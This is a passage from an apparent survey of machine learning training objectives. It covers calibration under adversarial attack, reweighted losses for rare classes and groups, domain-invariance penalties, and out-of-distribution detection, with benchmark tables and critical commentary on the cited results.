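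The bound is too loose to describe calibration on test data. Every misclassified example has a negative margin, which makes exp(−m_ε) greater than 1, so with ten classes and 5% test error the bound exceeds 0.45. Morosini and colleagues' residual networks misclassified about 15% to 25% of test images, which puts the bound above 1.3, although ECE cannot exceed 1. The term is also greater than 1 for correctly classified images that an attacker can alter to make the network misclassify them. For an ordinary network that fails on nearly every attacked image, the bound is therefore around 9 or more.

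Minimising this expectation doesn't lead to calibration either. Take a perfectly calibrated two-class network with confidence p and no attacker. Its expected exp(−m) is

p · (1 − p)/p + (1 − p) · p/(1 − p) = 1

The bound equals 1, the largest possible ECE, when the true ECE is zero. At 90% accuracy, the confidence that minimises the bound is 0.75, which makes the network underconfident by 0.15. An objective based on this bound could still improve calibration by offsetting overfitting, as focal loss does.

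### CalMO

Morosini and colleagues built an objective, CalMO, to enlarge the robust margin:

loss = CE + λ_r KL(p(x)‖p(x')) + λ_s ‖∇m(x)‖²

The second term is the TRADES penalty with a three-step attack. The third penalises how fast the margin changes with the input, so that a small change to the input can't remove a large margin. They fixed λ_r at 0.5 and λ_s at 0.01 without tuning and trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. The table gives test ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

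| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Gradient penalty only | TRADES penalty only | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 (75.2%) | 0.053 (80.8%) | 0.062 (78.2%) | 0.056 (80.1%) |
| AdamW | 0.061 (80.7%) | 0.047 (83.3%) | 0.039 (82.4%) | 0.045 (83.2%) |
| Muon | 0.065 (80.3%) | 0.046 (81.0%) | 0.052 (81.9%) | 0.019 (81.7%) |
| SAM | 0.020 (85.0%) | 0.016 (84.1%) | 0.021 (85.5%) | 0.017 (85.2%) |

CalMO had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with every optimiser, but the full objective was better than both of its parts only with Muon. With SAM, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Cross-entropy with SAM nearly matched the ECE of CalMO with Muon and was more accurate. The comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline, and fitting a single temperature might have given much of the same gain.

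### Lipschitz scaling training

Another way to combine robustness and calibration is to limit how fast the logits can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input an ℓ2 distance d moves the logit vector by at most Ld. No change smaller than

margin / (√2 L)

can then alter a correct prediction. Temperature scaling divides both the margin and L by T, so it leaves this certified distance unchanged. Limiting L during training does affect the distance, because the network has to learn a different function.

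A low limit L on the network's Lipschitz constant can also force low confidence. With L = 1, an input at distance 1 from the decision boundary has a logit gap of at most 1.41, so its confidence in a two-class problem is at most 0.80, even if the true probability is 1.

Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, uses this connection to choose the limit L. After each epoch, it fits a temperature T on held-out data and replaces L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and L decreases, while underconfidence increases L. LiST later fixes L and continues training with the held-out data included. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same L, about 35 in the main experiment.

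The loss can also subtract an offset from the correct logit during training, which encourages larger margins. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 or a Lipschitz version of it. AutoAttack accuracy is measured at an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 0.5, and certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Training | Clean | ECE | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0% | 0.047 | 0.3% | – |
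| Focal loss | 93.1% | 0.017 | 0.1% | – |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.0% | 0.077 | 61.9% | – |
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.1% | 0.230 | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7% | 0.016 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 0.008 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 0.012 | 53.0% | 63.1% |

LiST has the lowest ECE and a proof of robustness, but PGD adversarial training is far more robust to AutoAttack at the same clean accuracy. Chiron and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the other methods, although LiST fits a temperature after every epoch. Scaling would probably make the adversarially trained network much better calibrated, since nearly all its calibration error is in one direction.

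LiST is well calibrated with either offset, although its accuracy differs greatly between the two. The user therefore still has to choose the balance between accuracy and robustness, contrary to the argument that calibration identifies a natural one.

LiST's certificate covers the predicted class. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) instead bound how badly an attacker could miscalibrate each confidence bin of a trained classifier, and they tested the bounds on 11 medical image tasks. The bounds are only as reliable as the estimates they use of how fast confidence changes near each input.

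### Prediction sets under attack

A system can also express uncertainty by returning a set of classes. Split conformal prediction builds sets that contain the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores each held-out example as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class, then finds a value Q such that about 90% of the scores are at or below it. For a new input, the set contains every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − Q. If Q is 0.8 and the three largest probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, the set contains the first two classes.

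The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but the held-out and test examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Attacking only the test inputs breaks this condition. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, therefore attack the held-out examples too. This raises Q and enlarges the sets. If Q rises to 0.95 in the example, the set also includes the third class.

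When the attacks on the held-out data and the test data have the same strength, the examples are exchangeable again and coverage returns to its target. A stronger attack at test time lowers coverage, and a weaker one raises it. Qian and Xing confirmed this pattern with a Vision Transformer and a ResNet-50 on four image datasets. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for a range of test attack strengths around the one used on the held-out data.

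Adversarial training made the prediction sets much smaller under attack. An ordinary network often gives the correct class a very low probability on attacked images, so Q must be high and many wrong classes enter the set. Qian and Xing also offer a theorem to explain the smaller sets, but in its last step they treat a bound that decreases in a quantity as if it increased, so the evidence for smaller sets is experimental.

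The experiments used only the single-step FGSM attack, in both training and testing. Networks trained against FGSM can fail almost completely under PGD, and a stronger test attack would break exchangeability again. The reported coverage may therefore not hold against a stronger attacker.

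## Reweighted losses for groups, classes and domains

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst change to each input, but deployment data can also differ from training data in how often each kind of example appears. A disease that is rare in the training set may be common at a specialist clinic, or a background that usually appears with a label in training may no longer do so at deployment. The most direct response is to give some training examples more weight in the loss, so that the training average better reflects the data expected at deployment.

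### What a weight does

Suppose a two-class loss counts every positive example w times. For inputs whose true probability of being positive is p, the expected loss of predicting q is

−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of w = 9 on the loss for positives, the model predicts 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1. The weight multiplies the odds by w, which adds log w to the logit, so subtracting log 9 (about 2.2) from the logit recovers 0.1. Without that correction, the probabilities are calibrated only for a population in which the ratio of positives to negatives is nine times that of the training data.

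If only the decision matters, training with the weight and using a threshold of 0.5 is the same as training without it and using a threshold of 1/(1 + w), or 0.1 here. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes the same equivalence between shifting logits and moving a threshold. For an ideal network, shifting the logits after training therefore gives the same benefit as the weight. Weights are more useful when the model can't fit the true probabilities everywhere, because they then affect where it makes its errors.

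### Why weights can fade

A large network that fits its whole training set makes no errors there to redistribute. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same answer, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which smooth out some of the randomness, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

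The gradient explains the fading. For a correctly classified example with a large logit gap g, the cross-entropy gradient on the gap is about e^(−g) in size. A weight of w makes it

w e^(−g) = e^(−(g − log w))

so the example pulls as hard as an unweighted one whose gap is smaller by log w. Even for a weight of 256, that is a difference of only 5.5. The gaps keep growing once the network fits its training set, and a fixed difference matters less and less beside them. In a linear classifier, the decision boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training examples, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a formal theory of the effect.

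Anything that stops the gaps from growing should therefore preserve some of the loss weights' influence. Byrd and Lipton found that an ℓ2 penalty did this but dropout, which doesn't limit the size of the network's parameters, did not. Early stopping also preserves some influence. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas three or four epochs are usual. The drawback is that the effective weight then depends on the penalty strength or the stopping time. Discarding examples from one class did have a lasting effect on the predictions, presumably because it changes which examples lie near the boundary.

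Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting in these classifiers to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. Their loss behaves like cross-entropy at small margins m, but beyond a switching point it decays as 1/m^α. At α = 1, an example with weight w has a gradient of size w/m², the same as an unweighted example whose margin is √w times smaller. This ratio stays the same as the margins grow, so the weight continues to have an effect.

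The weights may still need to be much larger than the ratio between the class frequencies. In the high-dimensional linear problem that Wang and colleagues analyse, an example's influence grows only as the cube root of its weight, so a class ten times rarer needs a weight of about 1,000. With such weights, the test error can approach zero in cases where the error of the cross-entropy solution stays above 1/8.

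They also trained networks without regularisation past 100% training accuracy, on an imbalanced set of cat and dog images and on photographs of faces. Their loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both datasets, by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy. But early stopping improved results with both losses, and the two then performed similarly on the faces when both used the standard weights. Changing the loss's tail seems most useful to the few people who have to train to zero training error.

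### Rare classes

When some classes have thousands of examples and others a handful, a network can score well by neglecting the rare ones. Researchers therefore usually measure the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes with equal weight. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency targets this measure. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples (2019)* softens the weights by assuming that examples of a class increasingly duplicate one another. It replaces the count n with an effective number

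(1 − β^n) / (1 − β)

At β = 0.999, a class with 5,000 examples has an effective number of 993, and a class with 10 examples has an effective number of 9.96. The rarer class therefore gets about 100 times the weight, compared with 500 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

Another approach is to demand larger margins for rare classes. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, start from a bound on the balanced error of a two-class problem, which is roughly proportional to

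1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

where γ is a class's smallest training margin and n its number of examples. Shifting the decision boundary increases one margin at the other's expense while their sum stays fixed, and the bound is then lowest when each margin is proportional to n^(−1/4). A class with 50 examples should get 3.2 times the margin of a class with 5,000. Their loss, LDAM, subtracts an amount proportional to n^(−1/4) from the correct logit before the softmax.

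For a well-classified example, an offset to the logits acts like a weight on the loss, so its effect can fade in the same way. Cao and colleagues avoid this by scaling the features and the last layer's weight vectors to length one, which bounds the logits. They also found that applying class weights from the start of training produced worse features than using none, so they apply class weights only after the learning rate drops.

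Multiplying the logits by class-dependent factors has a more lasting effect. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proves that, in linear models, these factors give rare classes larger margins even at the end of training. In *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) combine such factors with inverse-frequency weights and report large gains over both plain class weights and the logit-adjusted loss described next.

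### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment extends the correction at the start of this section to many classes. If π_k is the share of class k in the training data and p_k is the network's probability for that class, then the probability the class would have if all classes were equally common is proportional to p_k/π_k. Suppose 90% of training examples belong to class A and 10% to class B, and the network gives an input probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Dividing by the shares and rescaling raises the probability of B to 0.79, so the prediction changes from A to B.

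*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) proposes two ways to use this. The first leaves training unchanged and predicts the class with the largest z_k − τ log π_k. The second adds τ log π_k to each logit inside the softmax during training and omits it at prediction. At τ = 1, the ideal solution of either version minimises the balanced error.

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition (2022)* emphasises that the version applied after training needs calibrated probabilities. If a network needs a temperature T to be calibrated, the corrected score z_k/T − log π_k ranks the classes in the same order as z_k − T log π_k. An overconfident network whose best temperature is 2 therefore needs τ = 2.

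Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, using the same network for all methods on each dataset. ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 training images per class, Places-LT contains scenes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of species. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes. "Rare" classes have fewer than 20 training images.

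| Method | ImageNet-LT | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.9% | 8.8% | 22.7% | 64.7% |
| Focal loss | 43.6% | 8.2% | 23.2% | 62.7% |
| LDAM | 50.7% | 25.6% | 21.2% | 60.8% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced samples | 49.5% | 27.0% | 27.7% | 68.3% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 50.3% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 69.5% |
| Logit adjustment in training, τ = 1 | 51.1% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 69.4% |
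| Logit adjustment in training, tuned τ | 51.6% | 32.9% | 30.1% | 70.2% |

Subtracting a few constants after ordinary training gives nearly all the benefit of the adjusted loss. Tuning τ adds less than a point, and that gain may be slightly overstated, because Zhu and colleagues appear to have used test results to choose τ for Places-LT. LDAM did well on ImageNet-LT but worse than cross-entropy on the other two datasets.

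This comparison does not include class weights, but *Beyond Static Costs (2026)* tested them with a ResNet-50. Effective-number weights raised accuracy from 38.9% to 40.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 57.3% to 61.1% on iNaturalist. These gains are useful but smaller than those from logit adjustment in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Much of the improvement on rare classes comes from predicting them more often, which lowers accuracy on common ones. On iNaturalist, logit adjustment during training raised accuracy on rare classes from 60.0% to 69.6% and lowered it on common ones from 75.3% to 69.3%. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models (2026)* tested six losses for classifying cells and found that logit adjustment had the lowest precision on rare classes, meaning that a larger share of its rare-class predictions were wrong. Class-balanced weights raised both precision (by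 0.031) and recall (by 0.054). The best choice of loss therefore depends on how much false positives on rare classes matter.

Weighting can improve calibration, despite distorting the probabilities that minimise the loss. *Too Sure to Be Safe (2026)* reports that class weights lowered the ECE and Brier score of a system that detects anomalies in computer logs, and cut its average confidence on errors from 0.996 to 0.718. The system was so confident in its errors without the weights that they were probably offsetting overfitting, as focal loss does.

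### Group DRO

A network can perform poorly on rare combinations of a class and another attribute, such as background, even when no class is rare. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background does well on average but poorly on waterbirds on land.

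Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ, x, y) | group g]

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train it by giving each group a weight q_g that rises with its loss. Each step updates

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss on group g)

then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1.0 and 0.2. With η = 0.1, the first group's weight is 0.52 after one step and, if the losses stay the same, 0.83 after twenty. The extra computation is under 5%.

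Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights. If the network fits every training example, the loss is near zero in every group, so there is no worst group to favour. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with either an ℓ2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength or very early stopping. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the network predicts hair colour, and the smallest group is blond men.

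| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone makes ordinary training worse, because a network that can't fit all the data fits the smallest group least well. Regularisation and the worst-group loss work only in combination. Small groups still overfit more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. This term is constant for each group, so it doesn't change the group's gradient, but it makes small groups count as the worst more often. With the strong ℓ2 penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

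Fixed weights can perform nearly as well as group DRO. After tuning every method over the same range of penalties and stopping times, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for sampling all groups equally often and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On both datasets, group DRO's lead over equal sampling was no more than about two standard errors. Its lead was clearest on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. There it reached 77.7%, while equal sampling (64.8%) did worse than ordinary training (66.4%).

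A group can also have a high loss because its labels are wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)* warns that group DRO may then overfit to the noise.

### Retraining the last layer

An ordinary network may already have the features it needs for rare groups but combine them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in 2022 by training networks in the usual way, then refitting only the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was about 93% on Waterbirds and 88% on CelebA, roughly the same as with group DRO. The comparison slightly favours their method because it trains on held-out data that group DRO uses only for tuning, but their method also needs far less computation and no special loss for the main network.

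For rare classes, the table above is less favourable to retraining the last layer, which did slightly worse than logit adjustment after training. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition (2026)* argues that any gain that retraining the last layer can achieve alone should be credited to that step, not to a more elaborate method that includes it. The same standard would be sensible for methods that target groups.

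*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness (2025)* reports that a penalty on the network's internal features gave higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO and the other methods compared on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. But every method in the comparison used group labels to choose the final model, even those designed to train without them.

### Invariance across domains

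Sometimes the training data come from several known sources, or domains, such as different hospitals, and the network has to work in a new one. Invariance penalties try to make it rely on relationships that hold in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. Its ideal is a set of features for which the same final classifier is the best possible in all domains. The practical version checks whether rescaling the logits would lower the loss in any one domain:

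loss = Σ_e [R_e + λ (dR_e(c·z)/dc at c = 1)²]

Here R_e is the average loss in domain e and R_e(c·z) is that loss after multiplying all the logits z by c. Krueger and colleagues' V-REx, from 2020, simply penalises differences in loss between domains:

loss = Σ_e R_e + λ · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated the idea with coloured digits. The shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. A classifier that uses only colour has the lower training loss if it reports a confidence of 0.85, which is its average accuracy. But it is underconfident by 0.05 in one domain and overconfident by 0.05 in the other. For a two-class network whose logit gap has the same size g on every input, the derivative in the IRM penalty is

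g · (confidence − accuracy in domain e)

With g = 1.73, this is −0.087 in one domain and 0.087 in the other, so the squared penalty is 0.0075 in each. The variance of the two losses is also 0.0075. A classifier that uses only shape, with a confidence of 0.75, has a penalty of zero under both methods, so it has the lower total loss when λ is large enough.

The IRM and V-REx penalties both nearly vanish once a network has memorised its training data, whichever features it uses. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2020 that, in a simple linear model, IRM can keep relying on misleading features unless there are more training domains than such features. V-REx penalises even a classifier that uses only the right features if its loss is higher in one domain, for example because one hospital's images are blurrier.

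The formula above suggests a link with calibration, which Wald and colleagues developed in 2021. If a two-class network is calibrated in a domain, the derivative in the IRM penalty is zero there. The reverse doesn't hold, because overconfidence on some predictions can cancel underconfidence on others. Wald and colleagues therefore require calibration at every confidence level in each training domain separately. The colour classifier fails this test even though it is perfectly calibrated on the two domains combined. Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough domains, a classifier that passes cannot rely on misleading features. They also turned the test into a training penalty by computing MMCE, which compares predictions in pairs, within each domain. On coloured digits and four realistic datasets, better calibration across the training domains was associated with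 better performance on new ones. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a network that gives every input the same confidence can also pass the test.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark in 2020 to compare such methods under the same conditions. Each dataset contains several domains, and the network trains on all but one and is tested on the one left out. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization? (2026)*, their study ran 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. These included IRM, V-REx and group DRO, and none of the 14 algorithms beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than about a point on average.

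Recent results for IRM are no better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts (2026)* reports an average accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. CORAL, which matches the statistics of the features across domains, reached 83.5%. Among newer methods, Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, reached 85.5%, and SAGM, a relative of sharpness-aware minimisation, reached 86.4%.

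How much such gains mean depends partly on how researchers choose the final model. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching (2025)* tried 20 configurations of each method and also found that both Fishr and its own method beat ordinary training on realistic datasets. But it selected models using validation data from the test domain, which is unavailable when the domain is new.

Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning (2026)* introduces a method that beat the alternatives by at least 2 points on average on three DomainBed datasets when only the layers after a frozen pretrained network were trained. When the whole network was fine-tuned and PACS photographs were the unseen domain, the method reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. Photographs are the easiest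 domain in PACS, so there was little room for improvement. Sketches would be a better test, because ordinary training reached only 37.6% on them with the frozen network.

Combining models helps more reliably than invariance penalties do. *High-Rate Mixout (2025)* describes ensembles and weight averaging as better than ordinary training and generally the best methods on these benchmarks, but its version of each combines 18 trained networks.

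## Training networks to recognise unfamiliar inputs

The losses in the previous section assume that every input belongs to a known class. A system that uses low confidence to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs will miss those that the network classifies confidently, and cross-entropy doesn't penalise such predictions because it is computed only on training inputs from the known classes. If the known classes are all animals and vehicles, the loss is the same whether the network classifies a house number with 10% confidence or 99%. Softmax also divides all the probability among the known classes, so the network can't reject them all.

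### Confidence far from the data

For networks with ReLU activations, confidence almost always approaches 1 far from the data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. Multiply an input x by a growing factor a. The result eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the logit of class k is

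a (v_k · x) + b_k

for a fixed vector v_k and number b_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls further ahead of the others as a grows, so its probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same vector v_k in any region, which is almost certain after normal training.

Temperature scaling doesn't stop the network's confidence from approaching 1 as a grows. Suppose the gap between two logits is 0.3a − 2. At a = 40, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the network reaches the same confidence at a = 73.

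Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network's confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. The network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the clipped images.

Their remedy adds a penalty on noise images u to the cross-entropy on real ones:

loss = CE(label, p(x)) + λ max_k log p_k(u)

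The penalty is lowest when all classes have equal probability. This version is called CEDA. A second version, ACET, first runs a PGD attack that changes the noise to raise the network's confidence. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
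| Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise also lowered confidence on house numbers, but it had no effect on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. The protection against attacks is also limited. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) found that both kinds of network were vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or shifting the unfamiliar image. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the network itself by adding an extra class, and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

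### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real images that belong to none of the known classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, with the loss

loss = CE(label, p(x)) + λ CE(uniform, p(x'))

where x' is an auxiliary image and λ is 0.5 for image tasks. The gradient on logit k of the auxiliary image is λ(p_k − 1/K). If a ten-class network gives such an image 90% confidence, the gradient on the top logit is 0.4, and training pushes that logit down.

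Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks for ten epochs using images from a collection of 80 million small pictures scraped from the web, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. Averaged over eight test sets, AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for a CIFAR-10 network and from 0.731 to 0.879 for a CIFAR-100 network. Classification error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. The method also raised the AUROC of a classifier of newsgroup posts from 0.827 to 0.977, using sentences from Wikipedia.

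Outlier exposure can improve calibration when a system receives both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one test, half the inputs were unfamiliar and every answer on them counted as wrong. A CIFAR-10 network with a fitted temperature had a root mean square calibration error of 0.194, and outlier exposure reduced this to 0.093. Outlier exposure changes the network's weights, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues used unrelated images only to fit a temperature.

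### Energy training

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it ignores their overall level. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) use a score that keeps this information:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is −2.4 for the first set of logits and −12.4 for the second. Lower energy should mean a more familiar input. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.00 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies were −11.2 for the photograph and −7.1 for the house number.

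Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data. Cross-entropy alone can't guarantee this, because adding any amount to all the logits of an input changes its energy and leaves the loss the same. Their training objective therefore controls the energy directly. It adds this penalty to cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x'))²

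With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a familiar image with energy −20 adds 9 to the penalty and an auxiliary image with energy −7 adds 4. Familiar images below −23 and auxiliary images above −5 add nothing. (The paper lists its candidate values for the two limits the other way round, which would leave no gap between the groups.)

Liu and colleagues compared energy training with outlier exposure, using the same auxiliary images and six test sets. Energy training raised AUROC from 0.983 to 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.852 to 0.885 on CIFAR-100. On an ordinary network trained without auxiliary images, the energy score reached 0.919 on CIFAR-10 and 0.796 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.909 and 0.755 for confidence.

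### Logit normalisation during training

Logit normalisation needs no auxiliary data. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that cross-entropy training enlarges the logits of unfamiliar inputs along with those of familiar ones. Their method, LogitNorm, from *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, divides the logit vector by its length before the softmax during training:

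loss = CE(label, softmax(z / (τ‖z‖)))

Doubling all the logits now leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can lower it only by changing the vector's direction. The setting τ has to be small. With ten classes and τ = 1, the correct class's probability could never exceed 0.24, even for a perfect prediction. Wei and colleagues used 0.04 on CIFAR-10. At test time, the detector uses the ordinary softmax confidence from the logits without normalisation. (The logit normalisation that repairs smoothed networks acts only after training.)

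Penalising logit length did not achieve the same result in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The AUROC column is an average over six test sets.

| Loss | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, SVHN | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.916 |
| Logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.969 |

The penalty shrinks the logits of both familiar and unfamiliar images. With LogitNorm, familiar images have logit vectors three times as long as those of unfamiliar images of house numbers, so the network is more confident on familiar images. The formula doesn't fully explain this difference, because the loss doesn't depend on the length of the logit vector.

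A network trained with LogitNorm can detect unfamiliar inputs well but be poorly calibrated before temperature scaling. Its logit vectors have such small norms at test time that its expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was 0.670, compared with 0.032 for cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, ECE was 0.004 for LogitNorm and 0.007 for cross-entropy.

### Results on OpenOOD

The original papers used different networks and test sets. They also differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs count as positives, so their false positive rates aren't always comparable. The OpenOOD benchmark tests many methods under the same conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which separates "near" test images, which resemble the training images, from "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far sets contain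 digits, textures and scenes. The table gives each method's AUROC. The first two methods both use a network trained with cross-entropy.

| Training classes | Test images | Confidence | Energy score | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
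| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.746 | – |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.915 | – |

LogitNorm improves detection of far images on every dataset, but its advantage on near images disappears as the number of classes grows. *AOE* (2026) found the same pattern on the 200-class version of ImageNet, where LogitNorm had an AUROC of 0.822 on near images, compared with 0.833 for the confidence of an ordinary network. The benchmark has no outlier exposure result for the full ImageNet because it is hard to find auxiliary images that don't overlap with the test sets. Its main results include the energy score but not energy training, so they don't test whether energy training outperforms outlier exposure, as Liu and colleagues reported.

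Some detectors that don't change training do better on ImageNet. ASH, which prunes and rescales the features of an ordinary network, scored 0.957 on far images and 0.782 on near ones. But on near images for CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.753, well below using the network's confidence alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting.

More recent work supports keeping cross-entropy as the default. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared it on OpenOOD with three other objectives, which train the network to place images near class prototypes, to keep similar images close together, or to rank them correctly. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection, both for unfamiliar images close to the training data and for those far from it. However, Denipitiyage, Menon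 and colleagues (2026) report in *Mining the Shadows* that even the best detectors on OpenOOD wrongly flag about 30% of familiar inputs.

### Do the outliers have to resemble the test images?

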